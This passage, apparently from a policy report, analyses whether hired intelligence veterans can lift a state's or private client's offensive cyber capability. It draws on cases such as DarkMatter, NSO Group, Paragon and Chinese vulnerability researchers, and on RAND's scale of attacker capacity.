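DarkMatter became less prominent after the press exposed its hacking, and some of its staff moved to another Abu Dhabi company, G42. The Emirates continued to spy on phones by other means. In 2019 the government was collecting conversations, contacts and locations through ToTok, a chat app that security researchers linked to DarkMatter. The app contained no exploit, and people installed it themselves. It had five million downloads on Android alone before Google removed it. Emirati officials denied that it was a spying tool.

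In July and August 2020, four operators of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware hacked the phones of 36 journalists and other staff at the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, attributed one of the four operators to the Emirates. Ten years after CyberPoint arrived, the country was still paying a foreign company for access to phones, so it had not become self-sufficient in hacking them. It may still have been able to build its own tools, since strong states also buy exploits.

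An attempted attack in 2025 is evidence of a more independent capability. In March, the security firm Check Point found that someone had tried to break into a major Turkish defence company with a Windows zero-day, which Microsoft fixed in June. Check Point's *Inside Stealth Falcon’s Espionage Campaign Using a Microsoft Zero-Day* attributes the attempt to Stealth Falcon, a group active since at least 2012. The group has also attacked government and defence targets in Qatar, Egypt and Yemen, according to Check Point Research's *CVE-2025-33053, Stealth Falcon and Horus* (2025).

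Check Point did not name a government. DeSombre and colleagues link Stealth Falcon to the Emirates, treating it as Citizen Lab's name for DarkMatter's operations. The group's interest in Qatar and Yemen fits that link, but many other governments have reason to spy on both countries. If the link is correct, the group was already active while CyberPoint held the contract, and it continued to operate after the move to DarkMatter and after the settlement.

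Stealth Falcon's tools had improved. In 2022 and 2023 the group adapted an implant that anyone could download. By 2025 it had written its own, which did little more than examine a machine and install further tools if the machine seemed valuable. Check Point thinks the group limited the implant to keep its better tools from being discovered, the kind of discipline an experienced operator teaches. The group also made mistakes. Part of the code meant to remove traces of the attack had a bug and did nothing. The zero-day came to light after a single file from the attack reached VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware.

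None of this shows who was doing the work in 2025. They may have been Emiratis whom the Americans had trained, newer recruits from other countries or a contractor's staff. It is also unclear whether they found the Windows flaw or bought it. Check Point says only that the group had acquired zero-days in the past. The attack is reasonable evidence that an Emirati capability survived the Americans' departure, but much weaker evidence that the Americans' skills did.

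Rankings of national cyber power help even less. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, assessed the Emirates only after Project Raven had ended, so there is no earlier score to compare. It judged that the Emirates had "yet to fulfil their potential". According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, it found that the country used cyber surveillance for intelligence but had no world-class strengths in other categories, which fits what is known of Project Raven.

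Voo, Hemani and Cassidy (2022) ranked 30 states in *National Cyber Power Index 2022* but did not include the Emirates. They warn that relying on public data places secretive states too low. Eric Rosenbach, whose centre at Harvard publishes the index, had earlier told CyberScoop that the Emirates was one of several countries becoming more capable. The highest praise came from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Al Defaiya's *UAE Leads Globally in Cybersecurity, Earning ‘Pioneering Model’ Title* (2024) reports that the country met all 80 criteria of the union's index. But that index covers cybersecurity, and a country can protect its own networks well without being able to break into others'.

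### What might the Emirates have achieved without them?

The Emirates' offensive capability clearly grew after 2008, but the American operators were only one of several causes. Clarke's firm had already helped found an agency. DarkMatter recruited Israelis and tried to hire at least six other foreign security researchers. The government was also asking for more. The team moved from hacking terrorists to hacking journalists because the Emirates wanted different targets, and it may have been able to hack journalists all along.

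The most obvious alternative was to buy finished products such as Pegasus, which reportedly cost the Emirates tens of millions of dollars, paid in instalments. If each of the 35 Americans had earned $200,000, their salaries would have come to $7 million a year, about what Crowdfense offered in 2026 for a single iPhone zero-click chain. The programme also had to pay for exploits, servers, housing and the contractor's profit, so its total cost would have been higher. Pegasus alone would probably have been enough for reading activists' phones. Citizen Lab found signs that someone had used it against Mansoor's phone in 2016, when DarkMatter was also using Karma.

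Pegasus would not have got the UAE into the internal networks of Qatari ministries or taught Emirati staff to run their own operations. These are the gains that most plausibly depended on hiring people, though not necessarily Americans. Israeli veterans or a good commercial team that tests companies' defences might have done the same work, though perhaps more slowly, and might have drawn less attention from the FBI.

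A similar state that had not hired such a team would make a useful comparison. Saudi Arabia looks like a candidate, since it is rich, faces the same threat from Iran and also bought Pegasus. The London institute gave it the same verdict as the Emirates, but the institute's categories are too broad to show whether one of the two is better at breaking into a ministry, so the shared verdict does not establish that the Americans made little lasting difference. The two countries' programmes may also not have been separate. Several people told the journalist Joseph Cox that DarkMatter had ties to Haboob, a Saudi company that had tried to buy zero-days from him without realising that he was a reporter.

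## How did other states and firms acquire their capability?

The Pegasus spyware that the Emirates bought came from Israel, as did some of the people DarkMatter recruited. Israel trains its own hackers, as do China and North Korea, so these three countries help show how far a state can get without hiring foreigners.

### NSO Group and its recruits

Israel's army steers some of its brightest conscripts to Unit 8200 and teaches them to hack, according to The Intercept's *How Israel became a hub for surveillance technology* (2016). But the unit trains very few people who can find flaws in the best-protected systems. A former military intelligence official told Israel Hayom, in *How the US led to Israel's offensive cyber collapse* (2025), that the whole country had perhaps a few dozen such people.

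Not every account treats NSO Group's founders as intelligence veterans. According to +972 Magazine's *‘We violated people’s privacy for a living’*, Shalev Hulio was an entrepreneur who entered the business long after his military service. Forbidden Stories' *The rise and fall of NSO Group* recounts that he and his friend Omri Lavie had earlier started a product placement company. NSO first marketed Pegasus to phone companies, whose technicians could use it to take over and repair customers' phones remotely.

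NSO acquired most of its hacking skill by hiring. Many of its developers had built and used similar tools during their military service. In 2014 it advertised for staff on a page for Unit 8200 alumni, and some recruits reportedly earned more than $30,000 a month. NSO's example suggests that a founder with money and a product idea doesn't need to be a veteran if there are enough veterans nearby to hire.

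When WhatsApp sued NSO in the United States, the firm's executives had to testify about its work. NSO broke into thousands of devices between 2018 and 2020, according to The Jerusalem Post. Courthouse News reported that NSO's Pegasus spyware could copy all of a user's data from a phone, and that the firm used anonymous servers and phone numbers so that nobody could trace an attack to the customer or to NSO. In 2019, NSO reportedly had 60 customers.

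European governments paid a standard price of $7 million to hack 15 devices at a time, and another $1 million or $2 million to hack phones abroad, which their own police could not seize.

NSO bought some of its exploits and found others itself. At the trial it admitted spending tens of millions of dollars a year on new ways to install its spyware, according to Meta's *Winning the Fight Against Spyware Merchant NSO* (2025). Meta owns WhatsApp and was suing the firm, but NSO had little reason to exaggerate this cost in court. A firm with many customers can spread it. If NSO spent $30 million a year and 60 customers shared the bill equally, each would pay $500,000 for a supply of exploits that a single government would have to fund alone. (The $30 million is an assumption.)

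NSO's customers may depend on the firm more than it has admitted. Amnesty International told Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, that NSO's internal documents show it running the servers that deliver Pegasus and monitoring customers' systems. On 2 December 2026, Tusk alleged that NSO had full access to what Poland's previous government collected with Pegasus. NSO has long denied having any such access, and Tusk was a target of the surveillance and a political opponent of the people who ordered it. Amnesty's narrower finding alone shows that a customer with well-trained staff could still lose Pegasus if NSO stopped running those servers.

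### What Israel supplied and could withdraw

The Israeli firms also had help from the state their veterans had served. The Defence Ministry must approve sales of Pegasus to foreign governments. NSO and Israeli officials deny any formal link beyond that, but OCCRP's *Co-Founder of Controversial Spyware Firm Had Israeli Diplomatic Passport* reports that Hulio entered Panama on a diplomatic passport in 2013 and told immigration officials he would stay at the Israeli embassy.

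Former intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that many firms supply the Israeli army before they export, and that the army can give them data they could not get elsewhere. One officer described soldiers who left the army and returned the next day to the same job as contractors, with only their salary changed. An operator who returns this way keeps nearly everything that Belgacom's attackers would have lost by leaving GCHQ, including the databases and the legal authority.

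This support depended on politics. In November 2021 the United States put NSO and another Israeli firm, Candiru, on a trade blacklist. Israel's Defence Ministry then cut the number of countries to which firms could export hacking tools from about 100 to 37. According to press reports cited by Israel Hayom, Israel had 18 offensive cyber firms in 2021 and six in 2023. The firms had lost customers, licences, and staff who feared American sanctions, but the industry's researchers were no less skilled. The drop in the number of firms overstates the loss of capability because many people took their skills to firms abroad.

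An Israeli licence also gave NSO little protection in foreign courts. WhatsApp got NSO's executives into court, which Belgian prosecutors never managed with GCHQ's staff. In October 2025 a judge barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users but cut the punitive damages from $167 million to $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*).

### Do teams carry more than individuals?

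Star analysts who changed banks with colleagues kept more of their performance than those who moved alone. The Israeli firms seem to fit that pattern, although public accounts of NSO describe a firm that hired many people from the same units one after another, and don't show that a working team left the army together. Recruits from one unit still share its vocabulary and habits and can vouch for each other, so they probably need less time to become a team.

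In 2022 the Israeli government considered buying NSO and placing it inside a state arms company or an intelligence service. L3Harris, Trenchant's parent company, later negotiated to buy the firm. Either could have tried to hire NSO's best researchers individually instead. But their plans to buy the whole firm are only weak evidence that the team was worth more together than its members were separately, because a buyer would also have acquired NSO's exploits and software.

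Paragon, a younger competitor, had closer ties to Unit 8200. Ehud Schneorson, who commanded the unit until 2017, co-founded the firm in 2019 and drew much of its staff from the unit, according to JNS's *Israeli cyber firm’s $1 billion exit endangers nation’s security, intel experts say*. About 50 Paragon employees returned to the unit as reservists after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Reserve duty can renew the knowledge of current tools and targets that veterans elsewhere gradually lose. It also lets an agency recover some of the skill it has lost to the private sector.

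An industry source told Israel Hayom that by 2020 Unit 8200 suspected several firms of having obtained its own developments, and that its commander stopped calling up their employees as reservists. In early 2025 Meta discovered how Paragon was breaking into phones. An anonymous senior member of Unit 8200 told an Israeli television programme that the unit then had to shut down some of its own capabilities. Paragon may have been using methods its staff had learned in the army, or people with the same training may have looked in the same places and found the same flaws. In either case, if the account is true, the unit lost access to some targets because of work its former members were doing elsewhere. The programme was highly critical of Paragon's sale to an American investment firm.

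That sale also transferred knowledge without anyone changing jobs. A Paragon employee told the programme that researchers at REDLattice, an American firm with the same new owner, had received a complete explanation of how Paragon's spyware works. Paragon's founders say its staff and business knowledge remain in Israel, which could be true even if REDLattice's researchers now understand the product.

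Groups that left Israel are a better test of what veterans can do without their old unit nearby. Industry sources say Israeli specialists have moved to Barcelona, Cyprus, Singapore, Malta and Dubai and develop comparable products there. These sources wanted the Israeli government to rescue their industry, so they had reason to exaggerate how many specialists had left. But SC Media's *Barcelona gaining reputation as spyware hub* reports several spyware companies and groups of Israeli researchers in Barcelona.

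Tal Dilian, a former commander of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, exported spyware from Cyprus. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports that his company installed Wi-Fi equipment at Larnaca airport in 2019 and used three of its access points to take data from over 9 million mobile devices. The company got this access through an ordinary business contract, when it would otherwise have needed a government to provide it. These cases suggest that experienced groups can build surveillance products outside Israel, but nobody has compared those products with what the same people built in Israel.

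Colleagues also tend to follow each other from firm to firm. At least a dozen of NSO's senior officials and staff joined Hulio's next company, Dream Security, according to The Intercept (2024). Dream protects infrastructure such as power installations, so their move doesn't show whether they could have rebuilt Pegasus. DFRLab's *Markets Matter* (2024) found that personal relationships persist across the spyware trade while company names change, which makes the trade hard to regulate.

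### China's civilian researchers

China gets many of its zero-days from private researchers who also work in public. In War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets*, Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich describes how researchers at technology companies find flaws in Western products, state agencies collect them, and hackers under government contract use some of them against foreign targets. At Pwn2Own, a contest in Canada where teams break into fully updated products for money, one Chinese team won 13% of the prizes in 2014, and Chinese teams won nearly 80% in 2017. By 2018 the Chinese government had barred the country's researchers from such contests abroad, and a Chinese contest replaced them.

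Since September 2021, Chinese researchers have had to report any zero-day to the state within 48 hours. Two months after the rule took effect, an engineer at Alibaba found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software that millions of people use. He reported it to the software's maker, and the authorities fined Alibaba for not telling them. The law gives China, for free, some of the flaws that other governments buy from brokers, but Chinese agencies or their contractors still have to turn a reported flaw into a working exploit.

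Benincasa also counted the flaws that Chinese researchers reported to Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android programme between 2017 and 2023. They made up 27% of all reports worldwide, and a few individuals made a large share of them. Yuki Chen submitted nearly 70% of the Microsoft flaws his team at the security company Qihoo 360 reported. In 2020 he and several teammates left to found Cyber Kunlun. Qihoo's reports to Microsoft then fell sharply, while the new firm's rose steadily. From 2021 to 2023 Cyber Kunlun made over 40% of all Chinese reports to Microsoft, and Chen wrote more than 60% of those, or about a quarter of the Chinese total.

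Zinuo Han moved without a team, leaving Qihoo in 2019, working briefly at Alibaba and joining the phone maker OPPO in 2021. At Qihoo, he and one colleague had submitted nearly all of their group's Android flaw reports. Qihoo's Android reports dropped when he left, and OPPO's rose sharply from 2022, largely because of him. By the end of 2023, OPPO was by far the largest Chinese contributor.

Chen and Han are the best public evidence on what happens when a vulnerability researcher changes employer. Han's success suggests that someone who finds flaws can move alone and stay highly productive, which supports the view that developers lose less than operators when they leave. OPPO may have helped by giving him phones to study and a reason to focus on Android. But Benincasa wrote about these two men because they were exceptional, and he would probably not have noticed a researcher whose output collapsed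 after a move. He also counted flaws reported to companies for fixing, and those counts don't show how many of the flaws would have made good exploits or how well either man would do inside a foreign network.

China's output shows that a state can find flaws in large numbers by recruiting at home instead of hiring foreigners. A mid-tier state could copy China's reporting law within a year, but it would gain little unless many good researchers already lived there. China has a huge technology industry and pays to develop talent. One of its contests, the 2024 Matrix Cup, offered $2.75 million in prizes, according to Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*. Israel shows that a much smaller country can also train its own people, though it relies on conscription to find them.

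DeSombre Bernsen found that even China was increasingly trying to recruit researchers from the Middle East and East Asia. It may need the extra skill, or it may want to keep them from working for the United States.

It is harder to tell how much China gets from its supply. Recorded Future, a security company, counted twelve zero-days in Chinese operations in 2023 and five in 2024. It thinks China is saving its best exploits for a crisis and using N-days in the meantime. Detected use would also fall if Chinese operators had become better at hiding, and the company acknowledges that its view is limited.

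### Learning from other people's attacks

A state can also take a rival's tools without hiring any of the rival's staff. DeSombre and colleagues describe ENFER, their name for a Russian contractor that works for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Russian researchers had caught malware that they attributed to a Five Eyes country, along with the zero-day exploit that delivered it. ENFER reportedly removed the parts of the exploit meant to prevent reuse and used it in other intrusions. In early 2016, a Chinese group was likewise using an exploit and an implant that appeared a year later in a leaked collection of apparently American tools.

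To copy an attack this way, a state has to detect it and have developers good enough to rebuild it. It also gets only the tools a rival happened to use against it. Capturing tools therefore helps states that already have skilled people more than it helps beginners.

ENFER also gained access to telephone networks through commercial work. A Russian telecom company hired it to look for weaknesses, and it learned how such networks operate. It then did similar tests for telecom companies abroad, and reportedly used some of the flaws it found to spy across the Middle East. Because its customers invited it in, ENFER didn't need the years that GCHQ spent getting into Belgacom. This account rests largely on confidential conversations, and DeSombre and colleagues don't give ENFER's real name, so outsiders can't check it.

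### North Korea and the Binance theft

North Korea trains its own operators. Sanctions make it hard for the country to recruit foreigners openly, so it steals some capability instead. DeSombre Bernsen reports that, since 2022, North Korea has consistently targeted vulnerability researchers around the world to take their tools and exploits.

On about 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the hackers took the money within minutes. *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe) reports that Binance's investigators looked into an engineer's compromised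 laptop.

If the FBI is right, a state with little access to foreign veterans can break into a rich technology company and take billions of dollars. Luck probably doesn't fully explain the theft, because Radcliffe reports that US authorities had already linked TraderTraitor to other high-value cryptocurrency thefts, though none as large.

But stealing money is easier in some ways than the gas operation. The thieves didn't need linguists to read what they took, and they could succeed even if Binance noticed within the hour. Someone spying on an energy ministry has to stay hidden until the negotiations end, and perhaps for years afterwards. The theft is therefore strong evidence that North Korea is skilled at breaking into networks, but much weaker evidence that it is skilled at staying in them unnoticed.

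### The cases side by side

The table includes the Emirates for comparison. "Host" means the state or company that the people worked for or from.

| Case | Who moved | What the host supplied | What resulted | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSO Group | Many individuals from the same military units | Recruits, export licences and an army that worked closely with such firms | Phone spyware for about 60 customers | Good on the product, thanks to court testimony; poor on how staff moved |
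| Paragon | A former commander and many people from his unit | The same, plus reserve duty | Phone spyware that Meta caught in use | Mostly anonymous officials and employees |
| Israeli groups abroad | Groups of unknown size | A base outside Israel and local contracts | Spyware firms in Cyprus and Barcelona | Thin, and partly from people with an interest |
| Cyber Kunlun, China | Yuki Chen with teammates | A large technology industry; the state claims the flaws they find | Over 40% of Chinese reports to Microsoft | Good counts, but of reported flaws only |
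| OPPO, China | Zinuo Han alone | A phone maker's resources, under the same law | The most Android reports of any Chinese company | As for Cyber Kunlun |
| ENFER, Russia | Nobody, as far as is known | Orders from the FSB and contracts with telecom companies | Reused exploits and access to phone networks | Confidential conversations |
| The Emirates | About 35 Americans, as a team | Money, targets and physical access to visitors | Intrusions into Qatari ministries and thousands of phones | Partly admitted, partly from former staff |
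| North Korea | Nobody, as far as is known | Training and protection from arrest at home | The theft of $6.3 billion | Firm on the loss; the FBI's word on who did it |

These cases are not a fair sample. A government that paid foreign veterans and got nothing useful has no reason to announce it, and reporters would have little to write about. Suppose ten states hire such teams and two succeed, but the public learns of both successes and only one of the eight failures. The success rate among known cases would be two out of three, when the real rate is two out of ten.

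Undetected programmes bias the sample the other way, because the most skilful teams are the least likely to be caught. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so the table can't show how often hiring veterans works.

Because of how cases come to light, there is much more public evidence about phone spyware, theft and flaw-finding than about long-term espionage, where an agency's stored traffic, partners and human agents probably matter most. Investigators found NSO's spyware on the phones of journalists and activists who had asked for help. Binance was almost certain to notice the loss of $6.3 billion, and Chen and Han appear in public rankings because they report flaws to the companies concerned. A team that reads a foreign ministry's files and is never noticed leaves no such evidence.

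## Can hired veterans raise a mid-tier state or a wealthy client to the top tier?

We can't tell from the known cases how often hiring veterans works, so it is more useful to compare what a hired team supplies with what the most demanding operations need. RAND has published a scale that allows this comparison.

### RAND's scale of operations

The scale has five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. RAND devised it in 2024 for companies that need to protect AI models, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reprints the definitions. An OC1 operation is roughly what one person with limited expertise could do in several days with $1,000. An OC2 operation is the work of one capable professional over several weeks, with up to $10,000. Operations at the top three levels are much larger.

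| | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Ten experienced security professionals | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | 1,000 people whose expertise in these fields is years ahead of what is public |
| Time | Several months | A year | Years |
| Budget | Up to $1 million | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 billion |
| In place beforehand | Major attack infrastructure, but no access to the target | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications | The same state resources, with infrastructure and access developed over decades |
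| Typical examples | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The steps describe operations rather than countries, so one agency may run an OC2 operation against a careless company and an OC5 operation against a nuclear programme in the same year. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the top cyber nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A hundred operations that each occupied 100 people for a year would need 10,000 people. A state that manages a single OC4 operation is therefore still far below the top tier, where states run them routinely and can mount an OC5 operation when a target matters enough.

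These numbers are rough. RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum, and the experts it consulted agreed much more about what attackers at OC1 to OC3 can do than about OC4 and OC5.

The difference between tiers also matters less for easy targets. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets explained that leading agencies use the least demanding technique that will get them in and escalate only when they have to. Against a company with ordinary defences, a few veterans might use the same methods as the NSA and get the same result. They would fall behind the NSA on a target that resists simple methods.

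### Twenty veterans for a year

A mid-tier state has money and some cyber units but lacks the leading powers' scale, access and experience. Suppose it hires twenty veterans for a year and puts them all on one operation, which gives it 20 person-years of work. An OC3 operation takes about 4 person-years if "several months" means five, so the team has roughly five times as much labour as it needs. An OC4 operation takes 100 person-years, and the team can supply only a fifth of that. An OC5 operation takes 3,000 person-years if it lasts three years, and the team can supply less than 1% of that.

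This assumes that the veterans work on nothing else, that each is as capable as one of RAND's experienced people, and that nobody helps them. Changing these assumptions gives quite different results.

| Change to the example | Person-years for one operation |
|---|---|
| The team runs three operations at once | About 7 |
| The veterans spend half their time teaching | 10 |
| They stay for five years | 100, spread over five years |
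| 80 local staff join, each half as productive as a veteran | 60 |
| 80 local staff join, each as productive as a veteran | 100 |

Keeping the veterans for five years matches OC4 nominally but not in practice. By the fifth year, the target will have replaced much of its equipment, and manufacturers will have fixed some of the flaws the team found in the first year.

Adding local staff is more promising. Most of the people in the gas operation were not operators, and a mid-tier state's intelligence service probably already employs linguists, lawyers, analysts and administrators. Twenty veterans could complete an OC4-sized team if the other eighty members are available and competent. Otherwise the veterans will spend much of the year doing the other members' work.

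For twenty exceptional people to do the work of a hundred, each would have to match five of the experienced people RAND describes. Some flaw-finders, such as Yuki Chen, may be that productive. But an OC4 team also includes linguists, people who recruit agents and people who get into buildings, and skill at finding flaws doesn't qualify someone for those jobs.

RAND's budget for OC4 is probably too low for a client who hires on the open market. It comes to $100,000 per person, about half of what DarkMatter paid some of its analysts. At DarkMatter's rates, salaries alone for 100 people would come to $20 million, though the extra cost would matter little to a rich government.

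### Money, teachers and time

A state that wants more than a hired team has to train its own people. GAO reported that training each operator costs the United States $220,000 to $500,000. At that rate, 100 operators would cost $22 million to $50 million, and 1,000 would cost $220 million to $500 million. If half of the trainees failed or left at the end of the course, the state would have to train 2,000 people to get 1,000 operators, which would cost $440 million to $1 billion.

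This estimate is too high in that many of the 1,000 people in an OC5 operation would not be operators, but it also leaves out salaries and facilities. Smeets said in the interview that many European cyber ranges cost a few million dollars, while the US Army was investing about a billion in one. With a billion-dollar range, the total before salaries would be around $2 billion at most, spread over many years. For comparison, RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. A wealthy mid-tier state could afford these costs, but some others could not.

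The state would run short of teachers first. If each of the twenty veterans can train five people at a time, and training takes three years, as it does for the slowest American trainees, the state has 100 operators after three years. If half of everyone trained so far then teaches five people each in every later round, it has 350 after six years and 1,225 after nine, provided nobody leaves. But if each teacher can handle only two pupils, the first class is 40 people and the total doubles every three years, so the state doesn't reach 1,000 until the eighteenth year.

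Faster courses would help, since the quickest Americans certify in about a year. More veterans would also help, but they are in short supply. The state also needs enough suitable recruits. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, the International Institute for Strategic Studies judged that Estonia and Singapore could not be world leaders in cyber power, despite exemplary defences, partly because they lacked home-grown technology industries and personnel.

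The graduates would still be inexperienced, and the American record suggests that this is the slowest problem to solve. In *Findings of the Commission on Cyber Force Generation* (2026), the transcript of a press call by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American research institute, the retired admiral Mark Montgomery described twelve years of struggle to build the US cyber force. He had been saying publicly that the military had too few people. Then someone from the NSA told him that the numbers were closer to sufficient than he implied, and that the military lacked "masters", the most skilled of three grades, above apprentices and journeymen.

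Montgomery favours a separate American cyber service, and his commission has drawn up plans for one, so he has reason to describe the present system as a failure. But a general complaint about numbers would have supported his case equally well, and he replaced it with a narrower one. He also said that departing staff had cited pay less than frustration with how the government organises cyber work. A wealthy state that attracts masters with high salaries may lose them for the same reason.

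Money helps least with access. An OC5 operation draws on access that a state has built up over decades, and a government that starts building it this year can't match that by 2030, however much it spends.

### Why veterans might lift a state

The case that hired veterans can raise a state or private client to the top tier is that they teach skills the client can build on, which a purchased exploit does not provide. DeSombre and colleagues argue that knowledge and training let the recipient adapt and develop capabilities beyond those it first received.

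Their main example is DarkMatter, which they describe as moving from dependence on American expertise to independent development. "Independent" is too strong, since Americans still managed the work on Karma. The programme no longer depended on an American contractor and its export licence, but it still needed foreign skill.

A veteran could also warn a new employer, in her first month, about mistakes that other governments took years to recognise. In the interview, Smeets said that some militaries believed a six-week course was enough to train an operator, while others came to realise that it takes at least a year. Smeets also said that several countries set up cyber commands that may operate only in wartime, so their staff get no real practice in peacetime and good people have little reason to stay. Montgomery complained that American services recruited for push-ups and running times and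 never asked whether a candidate could write code.

This advice saves the most time for a government that has not yet written its laws, chosen its recruits or built its cyber range. A government that already has a badly designed command must first dismantle it, against the wishes of the people who run it.

Smeets, a sceptic about rapid progress, accepts part of this case. According to American University, he argues that states should usually help partners develop their own underlying capabilities, because handing over cyber tools makes sense only in limited circumstances. A government that hires veterans is trying to get similar help without needing an ally's consent.

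### Why they might not

Smeets argues in *No Shortcuts* that the barriers to entering cyber conflict are still too high for many states. Part of his evidence is that dozens of states have cyber commands, but by his count only seven had carried out operations meant to disrupt or destroy something: the United States, China, Russia, Britain, North Korea, Iran and Israel.

That count is weaker evidence about veterans than it seems. It leaves out pure espionage, which is most of what the Emirates wanted from the Americans it hired. It may also miss states that can disrupt an enemy's networks but choose not to, because their laws forbid it or because they expect little benefit, both reasons Smeets discusses. So seven is a minimum for the number of capable states.

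Smeets makes a better argument in his account of how organisations improve. He describes an "experience curve" along which they progress as their people learn, the organisation grows and its technology gets better. Veterans mainly help with the learning, much of which still has to happen on the job. Smeets points to the Russian group Sandworm, which refined its methods over years of operating in Ukrainian networks. A new unit can't get that kind of experience from advisers who worked in other networks.

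The Netherlands offers suggestive evidence at best that much depends on an organisation's mandate. Smeets, who is Dutch, said that his country's intelligence service was well respected, while its military cyber command had never been deployed independently and might find it harder to recruit and keep talent. Both organisations draw on Dutch graduates, but they have different jobs, and a command that has never been deployed independently may still be competent.

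Hired veterans may know what is wrong with a client's cyber force but lack the authority to fix it. Joshua Stiefel, who worked on cyber policy for the House Armed Services Committee and co-chaired the commission, told the FDD press call that the head of US Cyber Command had held authority over incentive pay and assignments since 2017 but could not use it, because the law required him to coordinate with the chiefs of the military services. A foreign contractor advising a defence ministry will usually have far less influence than an American commander. In a small autocracy, however, a ruler who trusts the contractors could overrule the ministry, so their advice might take effect sooner than it would in Washington.

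### Speed, ceiling and durability

Much of the dispute arises because the two sides measure different things. DeSombre and colleagues ask whether a recipient becomes more dangerous, while Smeets asks whether a state gets a force that can produce a chosen effect at a chosen time. The Emirates could become much more dangerous to Qatar, journalists and activists without having such a force.

The published ratings differ for a similar reason. The Lieber Institute's *Firewalls and Fault Lines* credits Saudi Arabia and the Emirates with "mature cyber programs" that use offensive tools to disable infrastructure and collect intelligence at scale. The London institute's assessment was less favorable, but offensive capability was only one of the seven categories it rated, which also included strategy, digital dependence and global leadership. Even an excellent team of hackers could not raise a state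 to its first tier, which contained only the United States.

The two sides do disagree about speed. If success means breaking into a foreign ministry, those who expect veterans to raise a client's capability are right that it can happen quickly, because the veterans can do the work themselves. Building an organisation that can do it without them takes much longer. At least six years passed before the Emiratis' first known operations of their own, which fits Smeets's view better.

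They also differ on how high a state can rise. DeSombre and colleagues don't claim that recipients will match the NSA, but their argument sets no limit if skills keep growing after the first transfer. Smeets's argument suggests a limit, because the leading states are also learning and are much larger. Montgomery's commission estimated that a single American cyber service, responsible for both defensive and offensive operations, would need 30,000 people and cost $10 billion to $11 billion, most of which the existing services already spend.

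Capability doesn't depend only on size, however. Montgomery said that by most estimates China has about ten times as many offensive operators as the United States, but that this doesn't make it ten times better. A smaller state that spends fifteen years on two or three neighbours may also come to know their networks about as well as a leading power that has to watch the whole world. It would then get top-tier results against those neighbours and ordinary ones elsewhere. Israel's operations in Tehran are the nearest public example, but they don't show that hired foreigners could achieve the same.

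The evidence is thinnest on whether the gains last after the veterans leave. Smeets warned in the interview that a unit that carries out an impressive operation may be unable to repeat it ten years later, even if nobody leaves, because people forget skills they don't use. Departures make this worse. If a service has 100 trained operators and loses 15% of them each year without replacing them, it has 44 left after five years. To stay at 100, it has to train 15 people a year, which would cost $3.3 million to $7.5 million at American prices. The service could afford that, but it would also need some of its best local operators to stay and teach instead of taking better-paid jobs elsewhere.

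Three signs would suggest that a programme had passed this test: its local staff train the recruits, replace exploits as manufacturers fix the flaws they rely on, and get into kinds of target the veterans never attacked. Stealth Falcon's attempted attack on a Turkish defence company in 2025 might be such a sign, but nobody has shown who was behind it.

### What a mid-tier state can expect

Veterans can probably raise a mid-tier state to OC4 against a few chosen targets. They are very unlikely to raise it to the top tier, at least within the time they usually stay.

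The state's level depends on the target, because its legal cover and interception are strongest at home. If an exile phones relatives there, the state can intercept the call, a capability included in the definition of OC4. The same team would be working closer to OC3 against a ministry on another continent.

How much a state gains also depends on what it already has. Veterans hired by a state with no cyber unit will spend their first year finding offices, servers and recruits, while twenty more people add little to a strong service. The gain is probably largest in between, where a competent intelligence agency has analysts, linguists and a government that wants its reports, but lacks people who have run difficult operations. Such an agency could see results within a year or two. If it first has to train the other eighty people, it would need at least three years for the first class alone,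 and longer before anyone in that class becomes a master.

Some states might do better to look for a partner than to hire veterans. The London institute judged Germany and the Netherlands the strongest of the ten countries in its second volume, and found that partnerships with the United States and other capable states made up for gaps in their intelligence and offensive operations. Many mid-tier states can't get such a partnership, and those that can might damage it by recruiting the partner's former staff.

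Hiring veterans would not be enough to reach OC5. Even if a state hired 1,000 people, few would have skills years ahead of what is publicly known, and the state would still lack access built up over decades. Israel and China reached their present strength by training people at home over many years. A state could use veterans to start such a programme, but by the time it approached the top tier, most of its skill would have come from people it had trained itself.

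### What a private client can expect

A private client with a billion dollars could match the budget of an OC5 operation and still fall short of OC4. The definitions include legal cover and the interception of communications only from OC4 upwards, and a company or a rich individual has neither. RAND places industrial spies and well-known criminal groups at OC3. A client who hired twenty veterans would have more people and money than an OC3 operation, so its capability would probably fall between OC3 and OC4.

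That is enough to do serious harm. RAND lists 38 ways to steal an AI model from a company with only ordinary defences. It judged eight of them probably infeasible below OC4 but feasible at OC4 or OC5, so attackers without a state behind them are probably denied only a minority of the methods. Conti, a ransomware gang, is an example of what determined private attackers can achieve. Smeets, who has studied the gang, told Hear This Idea that it had staff and resources that many state actors lack, and that one of its campaigns led a government to declare a state of emergency.

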